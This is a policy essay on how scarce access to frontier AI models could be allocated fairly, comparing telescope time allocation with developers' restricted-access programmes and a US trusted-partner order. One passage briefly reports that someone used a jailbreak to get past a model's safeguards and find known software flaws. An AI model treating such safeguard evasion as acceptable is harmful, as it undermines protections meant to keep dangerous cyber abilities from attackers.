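# How to allocate scarce access to a powerful AI system fairly

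## What is scarce, who wants it and how scientific facilities ration

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Hardly any of its users hold a copy. The model runs in data centres that its developer owns or rents, and users send it text or files and receive answers over the internet. Access means permission and capacity to use such a model without possessing it. A developer allocating access can meter it, monitor how people use it and withdraw it, but can do none of this with a copy that someone else holds.

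More people, firms and states want access to the newest models than developers can serve or are willing to trust. At present, developers mostly decide who gets access, through prices, usage limits and, for a few models, lists of approved users. An international body could take over some of these decisions and learn from how scientists share large telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers. These cost too much for each research team to own one, and for decades committees of scientists have decided which teams can use them. How much that experience helps depends on why a model is scarce.

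### Two kinds of scarcity

Capacity scarcity comes from the specialised chips needed to run a model. The processing power they supply is called compute. When a request arrives, the chips first process the whole input and then produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step they have to load the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, from memory again. Loading them takes as long for one user as for several hundred, so developers answer many users in one batch.

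But adding users to a batch raises total output only up to a point. The research group Epoch AI, in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), calculated this limit for Kimi K2.6, then the most capable model that anyone could download, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, each added user raised the rack's total output until there were about 870 at once, after which extra users only slowed the others down. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the limit fell to about 130 users. Much of the new demand comes from AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out extended tasks such as writing software, and their inputs are typically long. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips worldwide could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from short requests, but only about 500 million from requests of 128,000 tokens.

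Scarcity is deliberate when a developer or a government withholds a model from most users because it fears what some of them would do with it, not because chips are short. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The current example is the US list of trusted partners, organisations that get early access to the most capable models under a June 2026 order.

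More chips would end capacity scarcity but not deliberate scarcity, since a developer with idle data centres would have the same reason to hold the model back. Deliberate scarcity could end with better safeguards, a reliable way of telling safe users from dangerous ones, or a freely downloadable model with the same abilities. Such a model may appear soon. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best downloadable model in October 2026 matched the cyber capabilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, withholding a model for its hacking skills delays public access to those skills by about half a year.

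The two kinds of scarcity also call for different decisions. Under capacity scarcity, claimants compete for the same time, and a ranking settles who has the better claim. Under deliberate scarcity, admitting a hospital takes nothing away from a university, and whether either can be trusted does not depend on who else applied. A body that ranked proposals and admitted the best hundred would also admit a dangerous applicant who wrote a good one. Charging more does not help either, because a hostile state can outbid most universities. A new model can be scarce in both ways at once, and the body then has good reason to decide separately whether each claimant can be trusted and how strong its claim to time is.

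### Who goes short, and for how long

Chips were scarce in 2026. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, chip production had become the tightest limit on new computing capacity. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had tightened its usage limits at peak hours. CNAS has a stake in stressing the shortage because it argues for steering chips to the United States and its allies, but rental prices also suggest a shortage. An Nvidia chip from 2023 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had some years earlier.

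Big AI companies can pay such prices. University researchers may not be able to, and the public money meant to help them is tiny by comparison. Congress approved 30 million dollars for the programme that gives American researchers computing power, in a year when the largest data-centre companies planned to invest around 690 billion. Many governments are in an even weaker position. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Other countries share the rest or ask for access to compute they don't own.

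Supply is nonetheless growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for compute. Unlike the compute figure, which counts only arithmetic, the agent figure also reflects memory and the links between chips, both of which have improved a great deal in newer chips.

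Demand may be growing faster than supply. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing around tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. Even the later, higher supply figure is well below ten. But the demand estimate is less reliable than the supply estimate, because it is based on the total number of tokens that Google and other providers process, and those totals combine small, cheap models with large ones.

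The shortage may pass, and an allocating body might then be rationing something that nobody lacks. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated from projected shipments of memory chips that two years' production of hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Working nonstop, those agents would put in as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will keep up or a glut will follow. People in the industry disagree about when the shortage will end. The head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, said in April that supply would catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until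 2030.

However, Li and Bye assume that the models stay the same. Their hundreds of millions of agents run on the best models of autumn 2026, but by the time the hardware is in place there will be newer models, which may be larger and need more computing power. Epoch AI expects something similar, in which developers may keep the largest models for uses that justify a high price while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match what the frontier could do before. In that case, AI in general would not be scarce, but each new model would be for some time after its release. This seems the more likely course, but nobody knows how long each period of scarcity would last. If it shrank to a few weeks, an allocating body would have little to do except decide whom to trust.

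### How a telescope allocates its time

Observatories allocate time in much the same way everywhere. The observatory publishes a call, teams submit proposals, staff check them, scientists score and rank them, and the highest-ranked proposals get time until it runs out (De Becker, 2026, *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*). The usual measure of competition is oversubscription, the time requested divided by the time available. At 10:1, teams request ten hours for each hour available.

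The James Webb Space Telescope, an infrared observatory that NASA developed with the European and Canadian space agencies, is an example of the usual process when demand is high. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs the telescope and allocates observing time once a year. STScI published the call for proposals for the fifth round, Cycle 5, on 1 August 2025, offering about 8,000 hours from July 2026.

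Each proposal came from a team led by a principal investigator (PI), who was responsible for it. The team made its scientific case on a fixed template and listed the observations it wanted and the hours they would take. The proposal could not reveal who the team's members were, as dual-anonymous review requires. STScI had received 2,930 proposals by the final deadline, a record for any major observatory according to *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026).

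In the formal checks that followed, reviewers flagged 183 proposals for possible rule breaches, and STScI disqualified 75 of them, mostly for altered templates, excess pages or clues to the team's identity. That left 2,855 valid proposals, of which 2,568 were for observing time, a total of 99,782 hours. The rest were mainly archival and theoretical projects that needed no new observations.

Most facilities also have their own specialists check whether the instrument can do what the team wants. De Becker describes this check as happening alongside the scientific review. At Webb it comes after the ranking and covers only the proposals that the committee has recommended. Webb's order saves labour, since specialists examine a few hundred proposals instead of nearly three thousand, but a project can win its place before anyone has confirmed in detail that it will work.

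A committee of 552 people reviewed the proposals (STScI, 2026). Reviewers graded requests of up to 20 hours separately, without meeting to discuss them. Requests of between 20 and 130 hours went to 18 discussion panels, and larger ones went to two executive committees. Panel members first gave preliminary grades on their own, then met to discuss and regrade only the best 30 to 35 per cent, so most proposals were eliminated without discussion. *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (Physics Today, 2024) surveyed facilities like this and found that their main criterion is scientific impact. Some other facilities have applicants review one another's proposals, an arrangement called distributed peer review.

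Each panel had a budget of hours in proportion to the hours teams requested from it. A panel that received a tenth of all requested time could expect about 800 hours. Each panel ranked its best proposals until they added up to twice its budget, so that there were replacements if a proposal near the top duplicated another or upset the balance of topics. The director of STScI then made the final selection from the ranked lists. On 13 March 2026 teams learned that STScI had accepted 254 programmes, 8.9 per cent of the valid proposals, and that 225 of them shared 8,009 hours. Teams had asked for about 12.5 hours for every hour awarded. The odds were worst for requests of 20 to 50 hours, at 14.2:1, and best for the smallest requests, at 9.6:1.

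Demand has kept rising. *Physics Today* reported oversubscription of about 9:1 for the 2024 cycle. For Cycle 6, which had a deadline of 1 October 2026, STScI's *JWST Observer News* reported 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, with 7,700 available, a ratio of 18:1. De Becker points out that managers can cite high oversubscription as proof of a telescope's importance when they ask for money. An AI body that depended on its funders would have the same motive to keep the queue long.

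The Webb telescope has roughly the same number of hours to allocate each year, and investment can't add more, but the supply of model time can grow. The schedule in STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) runs eleven months from the call for proposals to the first observations. If capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would roughly quadruple in those eleven months, and the model that teams had applied to use might no longer be the newest. It is reasonable to copy the steps of Webb's process for AI access, but copying its pace would mean allocating access based on how scarce it was nearly a year earlier.

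### An invented round

Suppose an international body works faster and allocates access every six months. It has secured 8,000 blocks of time on a frontier model, each block being a fixed amount of use. It receives 1,000 main applications for 80 blocks each, for a total of 80,000 blocks. The oversubscription is therefore 10:1, slightly lower than in Webb's Cycle 5.

The body could give everyone 8 blocks. Some projects would shrink to fit, but a drug-discovery team that needs 80 blocks to get through its candidate molecules may get nothing useful from 8. If the body meets requests in full instead, it can serve 100 applicants and must turn away 900.

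Most of those 900 refused applications will have deserved to be accepted. De Becker reckons that 80 to 90 per cent of the proposals in a typical telescope call are good or very good, with a very few per cent weak and about as many excellent. This is an experienced astronomer's impression rather than a count. At the upper figure, the 1,000 applications would include 50 excellent ones, 50 weak ones and 900 in between. The excellent ones would fill half the places, leaving 50 for the 900 good ones, so reviewers would have to refuse 17 out of every 18 good applications. De Becker warns that reviewers in this position tend to stop looking for merit and start looking for flaws.

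## How access to restricted models is decided today

In the spring of 2026, developers themselves chose who could use the AI models they withhold from the public. The US government began taking part in these decisions in June, first by emergency order and later through a framework that it has kept secret. No committee of scientists ranks the claims to access. The scarcity was deliberate in every case, because the models are unusually good at finding flaws in software.

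### The developers' own programmes

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky to release widely, and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to it. Anthropic admitted a group of launch partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own code and open-source code for flaws. It promised up to 100 million dollars in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

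Anthropic explains its choice of partners in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements. When places are few, this is a sensible way to prevent damage, because a vendor that repairs its software protects all its customers. But Anthropic was describing organisations it had already picked, and others could not use the description to predict their own chances. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes the programme as invite-only, with about 200 member firms in June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

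OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Daybreak's launch partners were mostly established security and network companies such as Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The programme had three tiers. The lowest offered GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, and the next, Trusted Access for Cyber, was open only to verified users. Firms can ask to become partners through an interest form, and OpenAI's staff contact those whose work they judge to be a good fit.

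Both companies had a commercial interest in whom they chose, unlike an observatory, which sells nothing to the teams it selects. Daybreak partners build and sell products that use OpenAI's models, and the early users of restricted models often included the developers' big business customers.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) on the day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. He gave officials 60 days to set up a system for the models with the strongest hacking abilities.

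1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified set of tests of a model's cyber abilities, together with the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has reached the threshold.
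3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The government's 30 days come before the trusted partners' access, and the public gets access last. Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot tell on its own whether its model has crossed it. The law firm Latham & Watkins warned developers to expect to have to ask. It also pointed out that the order does not define "trusted partners".

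The NSA's director helps both set and apply the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects to this concentration of authority because nobody outside the agencies has the position or expertise to catch a mistake.

Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a firm left off the list cannot use the order to challenge its exclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

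The order also leaves out most of the claimants that an international body would have to consider. It concerns only cyber abilities and provides early access for security, so the drug-discovery team in the invented round would not qualify. Trump did tell the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's 100-million-people yardstick would tend to miss these organisations, but the order doesn't reserve access for them or set out how they can apply.

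### Approval before there were rules

The framework was due on 1 August. The government began to control access well before then.

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model with safeguards that block risky requests, and was preparing to give Glasswing members Mythos 5, a version without some of those safeguards. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), cyber defenders from partner countries. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

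Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had used a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, to identify a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not made the directive public, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's account against it.

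Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported by Wingrove and Metz. Fatimah (2026) reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that an anonymous source put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions, and that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations or on what grounds. All of the partners were American. Glasswing had members in many countries, so the foreign ones had lost their places through no fault of their own. The Commerce Department lifted the bar on foreign users on 30 June.

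Two White House offices similarly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI gave around 20 companies access on 26 June.

It is not entirely clear how much say the government had in choosing the 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company's participation. In its announcement, OpenAI described a group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that it informed officials rather than asked their permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have seen the arrangement as closer to permission, since he wrote, "I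 just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The restriction lasted less than two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July.

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that such approval was becoming the rule. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was now dictating which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, which the developers had previously decided. One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving companies. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said that the developers alone decided their timing and scope.

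The report relies on anonymous sources, and its claim about Gold Eagle rests on just one. The denial also fits the text of the order. But the government had just taken two of Anthropic's models off the market and then decided who could have one of them back. A developer that had watched this happen would probably not see a voluntary request as fully optional. The June cases are good evidence that the government can control a partner list when it wants to, but it is much less certain that the government routinely approves every list.

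### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials went over the finished framework with developers on 4 August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but that neither term has a clear definition. Models that anyone can download seem to fall outside it.

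The leaks contain more detail about how the government would guard a model under review than about how anyone would become a trusted partner. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the model would be kept in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on the developer's own staff. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments.

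In September the framework was still secret. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, firms badly wanted trusted-partner status, but nobody outside the administration could explain how the programme worked. These firms did not know whether there was an application or what to put in it. By contrast, a university that wants time on the Webb telescope can read the rules months before the deadline.

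Later that month, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them, on the ground that the companies are American. The institute, a British state body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before that model's launch. If the companies comply, British testers will have less time to examine a model before its release, and a long American review could leave them with none.

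### Who can use what at the end of 2026

The clearest current example of a restricted model is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the public version. In risky areas, Fable's safeguards either stop it from answering or make it less capable. To get Mythos, security teams go through one verification programme and life scientists through another, whereas with Glasswing organisations had to wait for an invitation. The security programme also unlocks advanced cyber abilities on two of Anthropic's less powerful models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

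Most people lose little by not having Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks carried out by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. The restriction matters a great deal to someone who tests networks for weaknesses or designs proteins, but hardly at all to an economist. This suggests that an allocating body could give ordinary claimants the safeguarded version and examine only those who need the restricted abilities, instead of rationing the whole model because some of its abilities are dangerous.

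OpenAI also separates its models by risk. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that in August the company gave some Daybreak members GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse high-risk tasks, and added partners such as Accenture, IBM and Sophos.

The government's role is less clear. Anthropic does not state how many organisations can use Mythos 5.2, or whether officials still approve them. In October the Federation of American Scientists found no public, explicit criteria for trusted partners. The government approval that CNBC described in July may still work as its sources expected, may have become lighter, or may have lapsed for some models.

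### The case for a closed list

Defenders need a head start on attackers. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards. By that month, Glasswing's early partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and later attackers cannot use any that the partners repaired in time.

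A head start helps defenders only if they get access quickly. Epoch AI estimates that downloadable models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability, which suggests how long the head start might last. The Webb telescope's staff took more than seven months between a call for proposals and a decision. A body that worked at that pace would announce its chosen defenders at about the time when anyone, including attackers, could download a comparable model. Anthropic was able to add 150 organisations within two months of its first announcement because it was accountable to no one for the choice.

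Secrecy has a limited justification. A good test of hacking ability may contain working attacks on real software or show which attacks worry the government most, so publishing it would help attackers. This doesn't justify hiding the rules on who can apply. Publishing a rule that water utilities above a certain size are eligible, for example, would give an attacker almost no useful information.

A list of around 200 members is also far too short to cover the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic also reports that finding flaws is no longer what holds defenders back. The slow part is verifying them, disclosing them and getting patches out, which wider access to the model would only partly speed up.

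### The case against

The most basic complaint is that an excluded organisation cannot find out why it was excluded or do anything about it. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, compares the order with the government's drug approvals, vehicle safety rules and environmental permits, which combine published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually examine. Anthropic made a similar point when its models became unavailable in June. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the same standard would protect a utility that wanted to use the model.

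Secret rules also favour companies already involved in the process. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Nolan found that smaller developers worried customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. However, Forlini's sources counted several smaller companies at the August meeting, and some observers told Nolan that developers outside the framework might catch up faster because they face fewer hurdles.

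The advantage is probably clearer among users than among developers. A start-up that sells security software has to compete with Cisco and CrowdStrike, which had early access to a model the start-up could not buy. The harm is slight if the list stays closed for only a few weeks, but early access over several generations of models could determine which security companies survive.

Foreign claimants are in the weakest position. They depend on a government that owes them nothing and, as it showed in June, can quickly cut them off. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes frontier models as a new instrument of American influence, which the administration was withholding even from allies. A hospital in Kenya or a power company in Portugal has no vote in US elections, and Executive Order 14409 gives it no right it can enforce in a US court. This dependence is a large part of the case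 for an international body.

### A proposal for published criteria

The Federation's October proposal would keep the order's aims but change who does what. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by the non-profit MITRE, would become outside assessors of the government's standards for testing models. They already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The centres could catch a badly designed test, but they would not be independent of the government, which funds their work.

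Under the second change, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency that sets technical standards, would consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency and then publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for choosing trusted partners. A company that runs a regional power grid could read the criteria and see whether it qualified, even if no developer or official had heard of it.

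Liu concedes that outside assessment would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already exist. Publishing criteria should also cause little delay if officials write them before a model appears and reuse them for the next one. It could even save time, because officials would not have to assess each applicant from scratch. The proposal would do less for foreign claimants. They would know the rules, but a US agency would still write them and could exclude every foreigner.

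### What facilities make public

Unlike the application process for a telescope, the American arrangement leaves out most of the information an applicant or critic would want. The James Webb Space Telescope has a public call describing what is available and how to apply, and facilities generally publish the criteria their reviewers use. There is no public call for trusted partners, and there are no published criteria.

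Success rates are missing too. Webb's applicants can look up how many proposals succeeded in the last round and how the odds varied with the size of the request. For the restricted models, the public knows at best roughly how many organisations got access, sometimes only through a leak. Nobody has published how many asked for access and didn't get it. Without that figure, nobody can work out whether small or foreign firms fare worse than others, which is the first thing anyone checking the list for fairness would need to know.

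Many facilities also send unsuccessful teams the reviewers' comments, so that the teams can improve their proposals for the next round. A company that the government leaves off the list receives no such explanation, so it cannot tell whether it posed a security risk, did the wrong kind of work or was overlooked.

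## Securing a supply and setting up the body

An international body that published its criteria and success rates would be easier to check than the American list of trusted partners, but it would start with no model and no chips, and would depend on whoever agreed to provide them. STScI, by contrast, can offer 8,000 hours of telescope time because it runs the telescope. A supplier that can shut out one claimant, or cut off the body altogether, has a veto over every award the body makes.

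### Where model time could come from

The body could train its own model, but the states paying for it would have to agree on the money, the site and who controls the result. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from an Oxford research programme, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that the price of a leading training run would rise from about 0.5 billion dollars in 2025 to 2.8 billion in 2027 and 6.6 billion in 2028. The chips and equipment for a leading computing cluster would go from 3 billion to 20.6 billion between 2025 and 2028. These figures extrapolate past growth and may be much too low. The memo puts a 2026 run at about 1.1 billion, but it also cites Anthropic's chief executive, who expected 5 to 10 billion. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also pays for experiments and failed runs.

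Nobody can take back a model that the body has trained, but the body would still need chips, and Abecassis and colleagues concede that in practice these come from American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* adds that US export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology. Washington could not switch the model off, but it could stop the body from expanding or training a successor.

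Training a model also doesn't provide any time on it. Someone has to run the finished model, and the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues leave deployment for the members to settle, but it is the part that matters to the 1,000 applicants in the invented round.

Buying capacity is quicker and far cheaper than training a system, but the developer has to agree to sell and its government has to allow the sale. If a block costs $10,000, the round's 8,000 blocks cost $80 million, and two rounds a year cost $160 million. The money for the memo's 2027 training run would pay for more than seventeen years of rounds at that price.

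In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers, meaning mid-sized economies outside the United States and China, would waste money on a low-margin, winner-takes-all business if they tried to build a frontier model at all costs. Leicht thinks they should instead sign several overlapping import deals for the best models and keep somewhat weaker models of their own in reserve. An allocating body could do the same. Some potential claimants may not need the body, since *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) treats ordinary market access as sometimes enough, provided that prices do not hold back use.

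A contract to buy access cannot override an export order like the US ban on foreign users in June, and most of an international body's users would be foreign. If 5,000 of the body's 8,000 blocks came from one American developer and a similar order stopped them, the remaining 3,000 could meet 37 requests in full instead of 100, and oversubscription would rise from 10:1 to almost 27:1. The body would then have to decide which of its 100 winners to drop, preferably under a rule published beforehand.

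Developers could also donate capacity. Only the donor has to agree, and the body pays only for its own staff. At 10,000 dollars a block, the credits that Anthropic pledged to Project Glasswing could cover more than a full round, but the company chose the recipients itself. A body that accepted donations on those terms would be administering the donor's choices. It could insist on gifts without named recipients, but it would probably receive fewer donations. Donors can also stop giving at any time.

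A government could instead require developers to hand over a share of access. This would take a treaty, or legislation in a country that the developers cannot easily leave. One precedent is Chile, which receives a share of the observing time on foreign telescopes on its territory. Chile can ask for this because few places have skies as good as those over the Atacama Desert. Countries that host data centres have less to bargain with, because developers can find land and electricity elsewhere.

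Vaccines provide another precedent. Under the pandemic agreement that the World Health Organization's members adopted in 2025, manufacturers that join a system for sharing samples of dangerous germs would make 20 per cent of their pandemic output available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. In return, they would get the samples. An AI body would probably have nothing that developers want as badly. States also left the details of the vaccine scheme to an annex, which they had to negotiate before the agreement could take effect.

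Finally, the body could run a copy of someone else's model. If anyone can download the model, the body needs only chips and staff, and no permission beyond the licence. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility already does this, giving people around the world web access to Apertus, a Swiss open model, and to others like it (Taipei Times, 2025). According to ORF Middle East, Chinese downloadable models are now good enough for most business work at a fraction of American prices. The supplier cannot recall a downloaded copy, but it can stop releasing new models. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press for this as the models become more dangerous.

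Running a copy of a closed model is much harder to arrange. The developer would have to hand over its most valuable asset, its government would have to approve the transfer, and the body would become a target for every intelligence service that wanted the model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as something to learn from. The agency stores low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and a member state that accepts its inspections can buy reactor fuel there if its normal supply fails. A stored model would fall behind within months, whereas uranium keeps for decades. A thief could also copy the model and leave the original in place, so the theft could go unnoticed.

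A body with a budget in the hundreds of millions could most realistically start by buying access from several developers in more than one country, with a downloadable model on its own chips as a fallback. Most published proposals are more ambitious.

### Four proposals

Ho et al. and Abecassis et al. each designed an institution around access or joint development. So did Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), and the research group Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

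| Proposal | Source of the model | Who would run it | What participants would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: Frontier AI Collaborative | Contracts with developers, or funding for them | A partnership of states and companies | Affordable access for underserved societies, perhaps in return for accepting safety rules |
| Belfield: allied public-private partnership | Joint training runs | The United States, its allies and companies | Access to advanced chips, as a key incentive |
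| Abecassis and colleagues: multinational partnership | Joint training by mid-sized economies | The member states | Guaranteed access, with licences that could follow contributions |
| Forethought: "Intelsat for AGI" | Training by contracted companies | Founding states, with a US majority | Profits and influence for members; restricted access for cooperative outsiders |

Ho and colleagues propose the closest thing to an allocating body, a Collaborative that could work like Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with manufacturers on behalf of poor countries and promises to buy vaccines that do not exist yet. The Collaborative could pool money from member states and development programmes and set prices that poorer users can afford. More speculatively, states might accept limits on military AI in exchange for membership.

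They note that access does little for a country without the training, infrastructure and local firms to use it, and they doubt whether the Collaborative would be a better use of development money than the alternatives. A general-purpose model is also dual-use, meaning it can be used to help or to harm, so the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use it for non-peaceful ends. They do not explain how it would choose among the remaining claimants. Gavi does have a rule for this, under which a country qualifies only while its income per head is below a threshold. The Collaborative would need an equivalent, and a second rule for choosing between a ministry and a university in the same country.

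Belfield's partnership is part of a larger scheme in which an international agency would inspect how states regulate AI and would also promote research and benefit-sharing. Only states that passed inspection could import the most advanced chips. The partnership would begin with a pilot, scale up if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects a frontier training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of high-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power, an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The case for a joint project depends on this expense, and Belfield accepts that the case would be weaker if more computing power stopped producing better models. Access to chips gives governments an incentive, but it does not settle which hospital or laboratory inside a member state can use them, or what happens to people in states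 that fail inspection.

The Oxford memo is for countries that Abecassis and colleagues call bridge powers, which have talent, data and some computing capacity but cannot sustain a frontier developer alone. If these countries import American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut them off, but they fall behind if they refuse. Abecassis and colleagues propose that they pool resources, including the five large computing centres that the European Union plans, each with more than 100,000 chips. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes people who have worked in America for years and may not want to leave.

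One option the memo considers is scaling each member's licences to its contribution. The founding members would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or release it openly, and each choice leads to a different allocation problem. An open release leaves only chips to allocate, while a centrally run model needs a committee like those that allocate telescope time. Uppsala University (2026), in a follow-up, suggests starting with a few countries that share costs, access and the main decisions. Public AI (2025) has a similar plan for an international lab in which governments and companies take part, and calls it an "Airbus for AI" after the European aircraft maker.

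Forethought has the most detailed plan, set out in a note it describes as work in progress. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. All countries "in good standing", chiefly those that had stopped training frontier models, would receive 10 per cent, and outside states and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be allocated according to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

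With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could take every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine could block one. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model and whether a country is in good standing, but not how much capacity each country may buy, which appears to leave that to the American majority. Forethought has an exact rule for sharing the profits from the 10 per cent of equity, with half divided equally among the countries and half by population. The rule does not cover model time, for which cooperative outsiders get only the right to buy restricted access.

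### What governments set up in 2026

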